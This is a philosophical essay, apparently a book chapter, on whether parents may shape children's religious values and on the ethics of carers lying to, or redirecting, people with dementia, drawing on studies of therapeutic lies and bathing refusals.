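1. Adults have autonomy rights, so nobody may make certain choices for them without a very strong justification.
2. A child who grows into an autonomous adult will have these rights.
3. So nobody may make those choices for her then.
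4. So nobody may make those choices for her now.

Millum thinks the last step does not follow. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh refused to lend his pen yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but agrees today, Bailu may borrow it today. A small child is not yet autonomous, so there is no present decision to respect.

A decent reply is that Amitabh can answer today and a small child cannot. But doctors don't reshape a patient's nose just because she is in a coma and can't decide for herself. They wait, if waiting does no harm. So the view a person will later have can matter even when she has none now, although this leaves open which decisions can wait.

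Millum also thinks the maximal reading has absurd results. He imagines a father, Graeme, whose local sect admits only people baptised as infants. The sect offers to baptise his baby daughter at home for free. If Graeme refuses, he permanently closes an option to her, yet it is hard to believe that he wrongs her. The modest reading avoids this result, and Millum finds it plausible. But he objects that Feinberg gives no method for working out which options are enough, so people who invoke the right must settle that by other arguments. *No right to an open future* (2025) repeats the objection and concludes that talk of the right only obscures the considerations that matter.

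That seems too harsh on the modest version. A right to education also leaves open how many years of school are enough, and it is still useful. But Millum is right that Feinberg's argument cannot settle a case like the Amish one by itself.

The right has a more serious limitation in the case of religion, because parents who raise a child in their faith often leave all her options open but change what she wants. Millum points out that adults have no right that others refrain from influencing their preferences, provided the methods are acceptable. A missionary, for example, may knock on anybody's door. So parents who influence a child's preferences do not violate in advance a right she would have as an adult. But an adult can turn a missionary away, and a five-year-old can't do the same with the parents she lives with.

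### Three views of what parents may teach

On the common-sense view, parents may deliberately pass on their religion, or their atheism, as long as the child grows up able to think and choose for herself. Colin Macleod, whose version of this view Hohl discusses, adds that parents have their own interest in passing on their values. He holds that they may "provisionally privilege" those values but may not shield a child from other influences or from criticism of what they teach.

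Matthew Clayton (2013) argues in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* that parents should not enrol a child in a religion. He starts from the claim that governments should not promote a religion, because citizens who reject it would then live under rules they cannot endorse. He thinks the same reasoning applies to parents, because children do not choose their parents any more than citizens choose their state, and parents also force them to do things and shape their lives. A toddler cannot object, but the adult she becomes may, and parents know this in advance. Clayton applies the same restriction to atheists who encourage a young child to reject religion, and to parents with controversial views about sexuality or work.

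In *Independence for Children* (2025), Clayton argues that parents owe young children an upbringing guided by reasons the children can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values they come to hold. His argument relies on the risk that children will later reject their upbringing, which is a sounder basis than their later approval. But people can also reject a neutral upbringing. A woman who converts at forty, for example, may resent having missed a devout childhood. Clayton could reply that her parents at least did not choose her religion for her, but she might not see this as a kindness.

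Adam Swift reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* (2020). He argues that parents have authority over children because children need a close relationship with adults who love and guide them. That relationship would suffer if parents hid what they care about. So a Christian father may take his daughter to church to show her who he is, and he may hope that she comes to believe, but he may not take her there in order to make her a believer. Swift also cites the philosopher Andrée-Anne Cormier's suggestion that children might consent in retrospect to some deliberate shaping of their values, if it was necessary for the kind of relationship they needed to become autonomous. This kind of approval is less circular than the Amish woman's, since people of any religion or none can be glad that their parents were open with them.

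Clayton and Swift both require parents to set aside their belief that their view is correct when they make decisions likely to influence a child's values. Hohl calls this the exclusion condition and rejects it. She agrees with Clayton that others should not set a child's ends for her, but thinks his comparison of children with comatose patients is misleading. Unlike those patients, children ask questions and argue while their values form, and by four or five some ask about the nature of God. Trying to convince such a child is different from trying to control what she ends up believing, and Hohl objects only to control.

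These positions can differ widely on infant baptism. The Catholic Herald (2026) criticises a talk in which Mary McAleese, a former president of Ireland, argued that the Catholic Church restricts children's rights by treating baptised babies as members. Hohl prefers to treat baptism as a separate question, because the ceremony does not in itself influence what a baby will come to value.

### A bedtime conversation about God

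A five-year-old boy asks his Christian mother whether God is real. She says she believes so, and that when she is frightened she prays and feels that someone is listening. He asks how she knows. She says she can't prove it and that his uncle, who has thought about it a lot, disagrees. She tells him she would love him to believe it too.

Hohl sets five conditions on how parents try to convince a child. The mother meets all five, but she could easily have broken any one of them.

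| Hohl's condition | How the mother meets it | How she could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage questions and reflection | She answers him and asks what he thinks | She tells him that good boys don't ask |
| Be truthful | She admits that she cannot prove it | She says that all clever people believe in God |
| Do not punish disagreement | He says he isn't sure, and she reads him his story as usual | She skips the story |
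| Do not demand outward allegiance | She prays aloud and lets him listen | She makes him pray before she turns off the light |
| Respect other values | She says that his uncle has thought about it | She calls his uncle wicked |

Clayton would still object that the mother wants to make her son a Christian because she thinks Christianity is true. Swift would let her say all of it if she wants her son to know her, but would say she exceeds her authority if she is deliberately guiding him towards her faith. Yet the boy hears the same words in both cases, and few mothers could say at bedtime which of the two they were doing.

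Motives can change what an act is. The father who hurries his daughter home for a football match uses her for his own ends. But the mother acts for her son's sake whether she wants him to know her or to know God. Swift's better argument is that parental authority should extend only to making up for what a child lacks, and a five-year-old does not need anyone to settle his religion for him. Hohl can answer that the mother is not using her authority but trying to persuade her son, as she might a friend. How convincing this is depends on whether a five-year-old can understand that his mother's opinion is only an opinion.

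Her conditions are harder to apply if the mother believes in hell. Suppose she sincerely tells her son that people who reject God suffer for ever. She is being truthful and does not threaten to punish him herself, but he may be too frightened to think about whether it is true. The condition about punishment should cover this case, since a threat of divine punishment can silence a child just as a threat of losing his story can. Swift thinks such a mother has no option without a drawback. If she speaks, she puts heavy pressure on her son, and if she keeps quiet, she withholds what she sincerely thinks is a warning. He thinks a child could forgive parents in this position more easily than parents who cared only about adding to the number of believers.

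Nightly prayers are a more ordinary problem. Hohl accepts that children who pray with their parents every day may become Christians "before they even know it", and she considers this conditioning wrong. So parents may have the conversation but may not make the child pray afterwards, a rule many religious families would find very strict. Swift is slightly more lenient. He compares prayer to a Beethoven concert, which a parent who loves the music may make a child sit through, but he would not let compulsory prayer remain part of a child's daily routine for long.

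### When one household controls every influence

A mother who meets all five conditions may still be nearly the only person her son hears from about God. Hohl therefore adds another condition, that parents must ensure that other adults, whom they do not control, also influence the child's values. Friends who share the parents' views do not count. Atheist parents must let a believer make the case for Christianity, though they may then argue back. Parents may keep away anyone whose views are actually harmful, such as an advocate of beating children.

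In *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, Anca Gheaus argues that one household's control over a child is dangerous even when the parents are kind. Gheaus uses Robert Goodin's account of objectionable dependency, in which a relationship carries an unacceptable risk of abuse when one side has much more power, the other has a vital need, the powerful side can choose whether to meet it, and the weaker side has no one else to turn to. Raising a child unavoidably involves the first three conditions, but society can remove the fourth. Having two parents in the home does not solve the problem, because their interests are so closely tied that they tend to cover for each other's failings. Gheaus would require all children over the age of one to attend good nurseries and, later, schools that provide care as well as teaching.

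That argument is about care, but the same objection applies to a monopoly of influence. A boy who can ask only his parents about God cannot check what they tell him, and they may be mistaken even if they are kind.

John Tillson, a philosopher of education, goes further and argues that adults should not initiate children into religions at all. He holds that children have a claim against indoctrination because it can damage their ability to reason and deprives them of chances to form judgements from evidence. Gheaus (2024) sets out his case against religious initiation in *Enabling children to learn from religions whilst respecting their rights*. Tillson argues that religious beliefs affect much else that a person believes, and that reason does not compel anyone to accept them. A child who accepts false religious beliefs may miss the truth, and may keep other mistaken beliefs she built on them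 even after losing her faith. Tillson would teach children about religions without encouraging them to join one.

Gheaus answers that a child cannot understand a religion from descriptions alone, because much of it consists of practices and feelings. She would let believers of several faiths, and committed atheists, each make their case to children and invite them to join in, without bribes or appeals to guilt or the fear of death. She describes her own childhood in Romania, where her parents, a churchgoing neighbour, a grandmother of another religion and various atheists influenced her but nobody required her to believe anything. One happy childhood is weak evidence, and such mild initiation suits some religions better than others. Still, a child who has heard several adults sincerely disagree can more easily notice when one of them is wrong, which helps with Tillson's worry about false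 beliefs.

Frieda, Barbara and Vernon had gone to public school for eight years, so their parents had never been their only influence. But their fathers withdrew them at the age when they could have made the best use of other influences, partly to keep worldly values away from them. Hohl considers it manipulative to shut out other influences in order to control a child's values, however gently the parents talk at home. On her view the fathers probably wronged their children, even if all three were content to leave school. The best reason to doubt this is Hostetler's prediction that high school would destroy the Amish community. If that prediction was right, sending every Amish child to high school would eventually have left none of them an Amish life to choose.

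## Telling a widow with dementia that her husband is at work

In 2014 the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, set up a panel to work out what carers should say in situations such as when a widow with dementia asks where her husband is. Its 21 members included people with dementia, family carers and professionals. Kirtley and Williamson (2022) report in *What is Truth?* that the panel arranged the possible responses in order, from telling the whole truth, through looking for another meaning in the question, distracting the person and going along with what she believes, to lying. The panel advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as they can, and to move further from it only if the truth causes unnecessary distress.

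The widow's carer told her the truth at first, then lied without trying other answers. How well those answers work depends partly on how many times she has already asked.

### Five answers to her question

"He died nine years ago" can be the right answer the first time a widow asks where her husband is. The panel heard about care-home staff who took a widow, whom Kirtley and Williamson call Nora, to her own room when she asked for her husband. They looked at photographs with her, told stories about his life and described the beautiful funeral she had attended. Nora grieved, but she was also relieved, because she could stop searching for him. Supporting her in this way took time and privacy. A carer who says "He's dead, remember?" over supper tells her the same fact without any of that support.

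By the tenth time she asks, the truth has usually become a worse answer. Carter (2021), in *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, cites evidence that people with dementia often remember how a conversation made them feel for longer than what anyone said. If so, the widow may be miserable all evening without knowing why. She may also not believe the carer. Turner, Eccles and colleagues (2016), in *The use of the truth and deception in dementia care*, explain that many people with dementia become "time-shifted", meaning they take an earlier period of their lives for the present. If the widow thinks it is 1970, when her husband was alive, the news that he is dead sounds like a lie.

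The carer could instead ask a question, such as "How did you two meet?" This avoids saying anything false, and it may reveal what she wants, such as company or a chance to tell him something. A question is also easier to repeat than the truth, since a woman who has forgotten telling the story may enjoy telling it again. But it does not tell her where her husband is, and on some evenings she will notice that.

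"He isn't here tonight" is true but evasive. The carer picks those words so that the widow will go on thinking her husband is alive. They may satisfy her once, but she will eventually ask when he is coming back, and then the carer must tell her the truth, change the subject or lie. Evasion easily leads to lying. Kirtley and Williamson's own example of a distracting reply to Nora begins "I'm not sure", although the carer knows that Nora's husband is dead.

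A carer who goes along with her belief talks as if it were true: "He does work hard. What does he like for his supper?" She gets a pleasant conversation, but over many evenings the strain may fall mainly on the carer. One woman told the panel that going along with her mother's beliefs was the only way to calm her, but that "all of your life becomes untrue" and it badly damaged her own mental health.

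Finally, the lie the carer chose, "He's still at work," answers the widow's question, fits the life she remembers and lets her eat. But by the tenth time she asks, it may be nearly midnight, and she may start to worry about why he is so late. Everyone else who comes into the room also has to know the story.

It is more accurate to call the carer's answer a lie than an "untruth", since the carer believes it is false and wants the widow to believe it. The difference matters because the panel would allow lies only in extreme circumstances. Kirtley and Williamson reserve "lie" for blatant untruths that a carer initiates, and speak of "untruths" when a carer goes along with the person's own reality. The widow brought up her husband and already thought he was alive, so on their usage the carer may have told only an untruth. But she did not think he was at work until the carer told her so. *An ethnographic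 study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes a healthcare assistant who told a patient that their mother was at home and fine, and classifies this very similar reply as a blatant lie.

### How often staff lie, and why

Nearly all care staff seem to have lied to someone with dementia. Turner and colleagues cite a 2006 British survey by Ian James and others in which 96% of care staff said they lied to residents. In a much smaller survey, *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013), 20 respondents (69%) said they had lied to someone who lacked capacity because they judged it to be in the person's best interests, and 19 had approved lies by carers. Like the figures for parents, these percentages measure how many people lie, not how often.

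Murray and colleagues came closer to measuring frequency. Their lead researcher worked as a nurse on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia, and wrote down the lies she heard. In 338 hours she recorded 250 lies from 63 staff, about one every 80 minutes. She counted anything short of the whole truth, including jokes like "See you later alligator", so this figure exaggerates the amount of deception. But she could not hear everything said on the wards, and the staff knew she was listening.

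Many of the lies Murray and colleagues observed were close to automatic. Earlier researchers, who relied on what carers remembered, had tended to describe lying as a considered response to a dilemma. Blatant lies were the largest category in Murray and colleagues' study, and none were part of a patient's care plan. For example, a pharmacist told a patient who was asking for help "I will be 2 minutes", then left the ward and didn't come back.

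Turner and colleagues interviewed twelve staff at general hospitals. Most thought telling the truth was right in theory, but it was generally the response they liked least. They preferred to distract patients or pass the question to a colleague. Housekeepers and support workers spent the most time with patients but knew little about them, and did not think it was their place to upset anyone. Nurses knew more but had no time to comfort a patient they had upset. So each group thought the other was better placed to tell the truth. None of the twelve had openly discussed deception with their colleagues.

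*Care That Matters*, a study of nursing-home care, describes a woman who dressed to go out and asked where her husband was. He had been dead for several years, but a member of staff told her he was at the cottage with their son. Staff said they felt forced to carry on such lies when families had hidden the truth.

Staff also lie to get people to do things. In *Therapeutic lying*, a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, the reasons they gave for lying included calming patients and getting them to eat, take medicine or stay in the building. Lies meant to get patients to comply resemble the father's threat at the playground. The widow's carer mainly wants to spare her grief, though the lie also helps get her to eat her supper.

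### A taxonomy of therapeutic lies

*Key Dimensions of Therapeutic Lies in Dementia Care* (2019), by Mills, Jackman and two colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to sort these lies. The researchers asked 17 experienced clinicians to describe lies they had heard care-home staff tell, and collected 45 examples. Two other clinicians edited the examples into a standard form, and ten trainee psychologists each sorted them into piles of similar lies. The researchers then counted how many trainees had put each pair of lies in the same pile, and used these counts to group the lies statistically.

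Some lies were about somebody the resident was asking or worrying about, and others were about the resident herself. These two large groups divided into five types.

| Type of lie | Examples in the study | What the widow's carer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed fulfilment of a request | 5 | "He'll be here tomorrow." |
| Reassurance about someone's well-being | 8 | "He's fine, he's had his tea." |
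| Explanation of an absence | 9 | "He's still at work." |
| Enactment, or joining in with the resident's reality | 8 | "You don't have to cook for him tonight, it's your night off." |
| Fobbing off | 9 | "You can't ring him, the phone's broken." |

The types help distinguish lies that sound alike but have different effects. "He's still at work" explains where the husband is, but it does not tell the widow that he is safe. "He'll be here tomorrow" gives her something to look forward to, so she may be disappointed when he doesn't come. Almost two-thirds of the examples involved concern for another person, such as a dead parent or children who had grown up. Mills and Jackman conclude that carers should pay attention to the fears people with dementia have for others. The widow, for instance, may be worried that nobody has fed her husband, rather than lonely.

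The clinicians judged that 96% of the intentions behind the lies were in the resident's best interests, and none of them thought that a carer had lied for the carer's own benefit. But Mills and Jackman think the nine lies they call "fobbing off" were probably told by busy staff who wanted to get on with their work. The clinicians were guessing at other people's motives, and may have left out examples of bad practice. So the study is a better guide to the kinds of lie that staff tell than to why they tell them.

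### What people with dementia say

Day, James and colleagues (2011) interviewed people with dementia individually for *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, then interviewed them again to develop the ideas that had come up. The participants accepted lies told in the person's best interests. Whether a lie met that standard depended partly on whether the person was aware of it and why the carer told it.

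Some people with dementia are less accepting. Casey, Lynch and colleagues, in *Telling 'a good' or 'white lie'*, held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 unpaid carers. Some of those with memory problems said at first that no situation could justify a lie, though several softened when they thought about distress. One asked what good it did to make a woman suffer when she would forget it all again. Another wanted to hear about deaths "because I'm at that stage", meaning they could still take in the news. The participants with memory problems thought lying was never acceptable if the person was likely to realize. Some also feared that being lied to would take away more of their control over their own lives.

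On a charitable reading, the condition about awareness is a rough test of what the widow can cope with, because someone who can spot the lie can probably also understand the truth and so still has a use for it. The condition could also be read less charitably, as permission to lie as long as nobody gets caught.

All of these answers are hard to rely on because the people who can discuss lying in an interview are mostly not the people staff lie to most, and nobody knows whether those interviewed will feel the same in five years. Whether their present views could count as permission to lie to them is a separate question.

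The unpaid carers were divided too. One did not want to lead a relative "further into the fog". Another would happily tell "a massive whopper" to keep someone in a good mood. A third had learned that the woman she looked after would accept the absence of the carer's brother only if told he was working, because "he is not allowed to be enjoying himself". This suggests one reason why "at work" is such a useful lie.

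### What the guidance asks of carers

The Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* advises British families to tell a direct lie only when anything else would cause significant physical or psychological harm. It compares therapeutic lies to antipsychotic drugs, which doctors should use only in very select conditions and with extreme care.

Comparing therapeutic lies to antipsychotics is helpful up to a point. A doctor who prescribes an antipsychotic records the dose, watches for side effects and reviews whether the patient still needs it, but hardly anyone takes this care with lies. The comparison is limited because researchers have tested antipsychotics in trials, which gives the doctor some idea of the risks that a carer telling a therapeutic lie doesn't have.

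Alzheimers New Zealand's *When someone asks for mum* also recommends starting near the truth and lying only as a last resort, and adds that carers should ask whose needs a departure from the truth would meet. Its most useful point is that it is unfair to treat honesty purely as a personal skill when a home carer with fifteen minutes for three tasks cannot sit down and find out what "Where's Mum?" means.

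Professional guidelines are more demanding. FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* reproduces twelve that James and colleagues wrote for paid care workers in 2006. Before anyone lies, they require staff roughly to:

1. agree what counts as a lie in that setting;
2. assess the person's mental capacity;
3. consult the family and get their consent;
4. establish that the lie is in her best interests, by weighing its costs and benefits for her in particular;
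5. document the lie, and make sure that everybody tells the same one.

Staff should also have training in the problems of lying and alternatives to it. The Institute of Public Health in Ireland's *Should I lie?* (2016) suggests further questions, including how the lie will affect the carer. It also warns that professional codes require practitioners to tell the truth, so a nurse who follows the guidelines could still risk her registration.

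The second step is puzzling in the widow's case, because she is not making a decision. The nearest equivalent would be to ask whether she can understand the news of her husband's death, remember it and use it. She clearly understands it, because she weeps, but she can't remember it long enough to come to terms with it. An assessor who wrote that down would have a much better justification for the lie than one who wrote "lacks capacity".

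The carer has only a few seconds to answer, which is too short for any of these steps. There is time for them the next morning, and the widow will probably ask again that evening.

### What researchers have measured

Most research on therapeutic lies records what people think of them. Murray and colleagues say that nobody before them had observed the lies or their effects on patients. They found that lies told warmly to meet the patient's needs always went well, while lies told to get a job done often did not. When a nurse with an irritable manner told a patient that her daughter had rung to say she must take her painkillers, the patient let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth but later spat them out.

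This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that lying helps. The same observer judged both the staff's motives and the patients' reactions, so a lie may have looked kinder because it worked. There was also no comparison with other answers. One patient shouted for bread until a healthcare assistant promised to fetch some and walked out. The promise may have stopped the shouting, but the patient may also have stopped because nobody was there to hear it.

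Validation, the obvious alternative to test against lying, means responding to the feeling behind someone's words without correcting the facts. The carer might say, "You're missing him tonight," which can be entirely honest. But the evidence for validation is also poor. Neal and Barton Wright (2003), in *Validation therapy for dementia*, reviewed the randomized trials and found too little evidence to draw any conclusion, although two comparisons favoured validation, one on behaviour after six weeks and one on depression after a year.

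*Systematic Review of Psychological Approaches to the Management of Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* describes a randomized trial in which 88 patients received validation therapy, social contact or their usual care. A year later, nursing staff thought that the validation group had improved, but independent ratings showed no difference. Studies of lying to people with dementia may be unreliable for the same reason, since they have relied largely on the impressions of care staff.

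A decent trial of lying would recruit people with moderate or severe dementia who keep asking for someone who has died and become upset when they hear the truth. For each person, researchers would randomly choose the weeks when staff answered with an agreed lie and the weeks when they answered with validation. The validation would have to be honest, because Murray and colleagues found that staff often validate feelings by saying untrue things. Staff would need to give both answers with the same warmth and spend the same time on each, and they would stop using either answer with anyone it clearly made worse.

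People who did not know which answer the patient had heard would then rate her distress a few minutes after the answer and again at bedtime, perhaps from video with the sound off. The researchers would also count how often she repeated the question. Such a trial could show which answer calms people better, but not whether months of lying make them trust their carers less, since each person would hear both answers. To find that out, researchers would have to assign whole care homes to one policy or the other and follow the residents for much longer.

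### Whether she is owed the truth

Rebecca Dresser, an American scholar of law and bioethics, argued in 2021 for a rebuttable presumption against deceiving people with dementia, meaning that a carer who wants to lie has to justify it. Putting the burden on the carer seems right when there is so little evidence that lying helps. It would also stop staff from treating a diagnosis of dementia as enough reason to lie.

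The carer has some justification for lying, since the widow wept every time she heard the truth and never remembered it. This shows that the truth hurts her, at least when told as it was on those evenings. But the carer has not tried asking her about her husband or acknowledging that she misses him, so it has not been shown that she needs a lie.

Carter thinks that deceiving people with dementia can be a way of respecting them. On this view, carers who insist on correcting someone who cannot retain the correction treat the abilities she has lost as more important than the ones she still has. A mistaken belief that persists despite repeated correction is part of what Carter calls the person's "parallel subjectivity", her own consistent understanding of the world, and carers should avoid contradicting it. They should first try to meet the need behind the belief without saying anything to disturb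 it, then redirect her, and only then answer as if the belief were true.

Carter applies this to the case of Garth, who went to his husband's funeral but keeps asking where his husband is. Because the death is recent, carers may begin by correcting him, which might help him to grieve. If he goes on asking, they should offer comfort, then a walk or a cup of tea. If that fails too, they may say, "he can't be with us right now, but he loves you very much." Carter recommends staying as close to the truth as the person's needs allow, and rules out absurdities such as pretending to be the husband. By this standard, the widow's belief is persistent enough, but the carer has skipped two steps, and "He's still at work" is further from the truth than it has to be.

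Two of Carter's other cases are harder to reconcile with the view. Florence, who has long believed that she is pregnant, cries out in a crowded lounge that she is about to give birth. Her carers may call it a false alarm, because the panic is temporary even if the belief in the pregnancy is not, and this seems humane. Steve attacks another resident, whom he wrongly accuses of stealing from him. If nothing else works, Carter would move him to another home and let staff tell him that he should not have to live with somebody who has hurt him. This is much harder to accept as respect for Steve, because he loses his home to protect other residents from him, and what staff tell him hides this. Moving him may well be necessary, but the lie then makes him less likely to object as well as comforting him.

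Critics of therapeutic lying worry about its effects over time. *Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* found that benevolent deception reinforced "social death", in which others stop treating someone as a person who can take part in ordinary life. Once everyone has decided that the widow can't handle the truth, they may also stop telling her about her grandson's divorce or her own test results. The panel similarly said that sadness and conflict are part of adult life, and that carers should aim for well-being and not just happiness. This is a serious objection to habitual lying, but it is weaker against this particular lie, since the widow already grieved for her husband nine years ago and hearing the news again each evening does not seem to help her come to terms with his death.

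Another objection is that people may give the widow conflicting answers. The carer says her husband is at work, the night nurse says he has gone fishing, and her daughter, who hates lying, says he is dead. The widow may forget each answer but still feel that people are hiding something. The guidelines address this by requiring everyone to tell the same lie, but that is little help on wards like those in Turner and colleagues' study, where staff never discuss the subject. The risk is greatest for people who are already suspicious. Kirtley and Williamson note that people with paranoid beliefs often look for evidence that others are lying to them, and conflicting answers would provide it.

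Critics also say that the lies mostly suit the staff. Some plainly do, as the pharmacist's did. But convenience is not a reliable sign that an answer is wrong, because telling the blunt truth is quick too. A stronger sign would be that a carer never tried anything slower than a lie, even on a quiet evening.

So the carer should not have gone straight from the truth to "He's still at work", though it was understandable when the woman was about to cry. Tomorrow the carer could ask how they met, or say that she must be missing him. If she is still frightened, "He can't be here tonight" will often be enough, and if it isn't, the lie about work is better than another evening of fresh grief. The panel also advises carers to try the truth again from time to time, because memory and understanding fluctuate. If she asks one morning whether he is dead, the carer should say yes, and should have time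 to sit with her afterwards.

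## Getting someone to wash by changing the subject

A carer comes to help a man with dementia wash before breakfast. He says he isn't having a wash. Instead of arguing, she asks whether he ever got rid of the slugs on his dahlias, and offers him her arm. He tells her he used beer traps, and they discuss them all the way down the corridor. When they reach the bathroom, he is already rolling up his sleeves.

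This is redirection, which means moving a person's attention or activity elsewhere without saying anything false. Unlike the widow's carer, this one did not lie. But the man refused to wash five minutes ago, and now he is going along with it although nobody has given him a reason to change his mind.

### Three accounts, three answers

If manipulation is hidden influence, she is probably manipulating the man, because he is unlikely to realise that she brought up the slugs to get him down the corridor. She could easily be open about her aim and say, "Come and get washed, and tell me about the dahlias on the way," which might work nearly as well. Noggle rejects hiddenness as the test, however, because a person can know that someone is tempting him or playing on his emotions and still give in.

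On Noggle's own account, she manipulates him if she means to draw his attention away from what is relevant to his choice. A manipulator can do that without saying anything false, by raising irrelevant facts or by supplying so many facts that the person loses track of the relevant ones. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. Talking about the dahlias is much kinder, but they too are irrelevant to his decision about washing.

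Although that seems to make the carer a manipulator, she may be more like a mother who describes a burn to make her son properly wary of the stove, which Noggle would call "non-rational counselling". If the carer thinks that dread of the bathroom is taking up far too much of the man's attention, she may be talking about dahlias to reduce it. But if she has never wondered why he refuses to wash and only knows that dahlias work, she can hardly be counselling him.

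He is enjoying the conversation and could turn back, so on the pressure account she does nothing manipulative unless her arm is steering him.

Noggle's account is the most useful here because it focuses on what the carer thinks of the refusal. But it clears her of manipulation too easily if she sincerely believes every refusal is a symptom of dementia. Noggle accepts results like this. He says a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anybody, though his racism is still wrong and may do more damage than manipulation would. Likewise, a carer who never takes a resident's "no" seriously may wrong him without manipulating him.

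### Restraint, or a way of avoiding it

The Norwegian researchers Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen put distraction in unflattering company. In a 2020 article on nursing homes, they described five types of "informal restraint", by which staff limit residents' movement or override their preferences without physically restraining them. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, summarise the five:

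- diverting attention, for example by showing photographs to someone who might otherwise protest at being washed;
- white lies that go along with what the resident believes;
- persuasion and personal pressure;
- offers in return for cooperation;
- threats, such as sending a resident back to their room.

Øye and Jacobsen also found a "grey zone", which includes seating someone in a chair so low and deep that they can't get up alone.

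*Do organisational constraints explain the use of restraint?* (Øye, Jacobsen and Mekki, 2017) defines restraint as hindering residents' free movement and will, and includes "interactional" restraint. The carer's chat about photographs fits this definition because it hindered the man's will not to wash, though it may seem unfair to list it alongside threats.

In *How to avoid and prevent coercion in nursing homes*, another Norwegian study, deflecting and persuading residents were among the most common ways nursing-home staff said they avoided coercion. So the same conversation can count as restraint in one study and as an alternative to coercion in another. Both descriptions are fair, because talking about dahlias is far better than holding a man's arms while someone else undresses him, but it still gets round his refusal.

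Calling something "restraint" does little to show how serious the wrong is, since the word covers both distracting someone with photographs and threatening them. It is mainly useful for making people notice something they would otherwise overlook. Regulators in several countries tell staff to use as little restraint as possible, but a carer who distracts someone by talking about slugs is unlikely to report it as restraint.

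### Whether it helps that nobody lied

Tieu (2021), in *Truth and diversion*, defends a technique called diversion, which resembles the carer's but involves more deception. It affirms a person's false belief and creates the false impression that someone will fulfil their request. Suppose the man wants to go out and water the dahlias he left behind when he moved into the home. A carer who says "Let's get you washed first" is diverting him in Tieu's sense, because he will expect to go out afterwards.

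Tieu thinks that diversion raises the same ethical issues as therapeutic lying, even when the carer says nothing false, and that the same argument can justify it. In Tieu's view, diversion is consistent with person-centred care (care built around the individual's needs) when its main aim is the person's safety and well-being, but we should be wary of it when it mainly benefits carers or their employers.

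Still, lying seems to add a further wrong. Noggle discusses Charles Fried's view that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises to assert only what they believe. A carer who falsely says "The doctor's coming at nine, so you have to be clean" breaks that promise, and the man may spend the morning waiting for a doctor. Asking him about slugs doesn't break that promise or give him a false belief, and he could still stop in the corridor and object that he had refused a wash.

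A competent adult whose friend changes the subject can usually change it back, but a man with dementia may forget that he objected to washing. Being free to raise the objection again therefore protects him least when his memory is worst.

Carers can also mislead people with true statements. *Bathing Without a Battle*, an American training video from 2003, went to more than 15,000 nursing homes. In one scene a resident says she doesn't want a bath, and the aide replies that they'll give her a "wash up" instead of a bath. The narrator calls this skilful. It is a real compromise if the wash is shorter and the resident can keep her nightdress on, but if the aide then undresses her and scrubs her all over, the aide has deceived her without saying anything clearly false.

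*Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) criticises the video more broadly. A nurse in the video says that residents have the right to refuse a bath, then praises her aides for finding ways to keep them clean anyway. The paper argues that residents can therefore refuse a method of washing but never the washing itself, and that the video treats their refusals as problems for staff to solve. This is a serious complaint against the garden conversation too, even though everything the carer said was true.

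So manipulation without a lie is usually somewhat less wrong than the same manipulation with one, but avoiding a lie doesn't make it acceptable. Avoiding the lie may even make carers less careful, because a carer who would hesitate to invent a doctor's visit can distract the same man every morning without feeling she has to justify it.

### A passing fear and a settled wish

Suppose the man refuses because the water ran cold last week. Staff have since repaired the boiler, and he usually cheers up once he feels the warm water. The carer's change of subject distracts him from a fear of something that won't happen, and he loses nothing he cares about.

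Now suppose he has washed alone, in the evening, all his adult life, and hates a stranger seeing him undressed. He may no longer be able to explain this, so he only says "no". The same conversation then gets him to wash despite something he values. He may look just as cheerful in the bathroom, so his cheerfulness doesn't show that the carer did right. Morris and colleagues point out that pleasure doesn't rule out coercion when a person had no real chance to refuse.

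Telling the two apart takes some investigation. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) draws on 71 sources and 15 interviews to explain why people with dementia accept or refuse help. Someone may refuse because he is hungry or in pain, doesn't recognise the carer, or feels rushed. One professional described staff taking a bowl of tepid water to people who were still warm in bed. Distraction can hide any of these causes. If the man's shoulder hurts when he lifts his arm, a story about slugs may get him through the wash without anyone thinking to give him a painkiller.

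Backhouse and colleagues prefer the word "engagement" to "distraction". A professional told them that some people will get dressed only if the carer sings, because the two of them are "tuning into each other". The word partly fits, since singing with somebody is a way of being with him as well as a way of getting his shirt on. But if the carer sings so that he won't notice the shirt, the singing is still a distraction. Only one of the 15 people interviewed had dementia, so the preference for "engagement" comes mostly from people on the caring side.

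Sometimes a carer should override even a settled wish. If the man has soiled himself and his skin is breaking down, distracting him is better than leaving him as he is or holding him down. Morris and colleagues say they are not arguing against all washing of people who refuse it, and they offer no method for deciding which refusals are authentic. More than half of the 35 residents interviewed for *Coercion in nursing homes* accepted even coercion, and trusted staff to act in their interest. Their acceptance depended strongly on the person not understanding the situation, and on a need to prevent health risks or preserve dignity. An ordinary wash that could wait until evening hardly meets those conditions.

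### Changing the wash

When a man with dementia refuses a wash, the carer can often change the offer. He might accept an evening wash, a male carer or a flannel he can use himself.

The best-known test of this approach is a 2004 randomized trial by Philip Sloane and colleagues, with 69 residents of 15 nursing homes. Some residents had person-centred showers, which staff adapted to each person's comfort and preferences. Others had towel baths, staying in bed, covered and warm, while a carer cleaned them through a damp towel with no-rinse soap. A control group had their usual baths or showers. Aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with the adapted showers, 60% with the towel baths and 7% in the control group, where the drop could easily have been chance.

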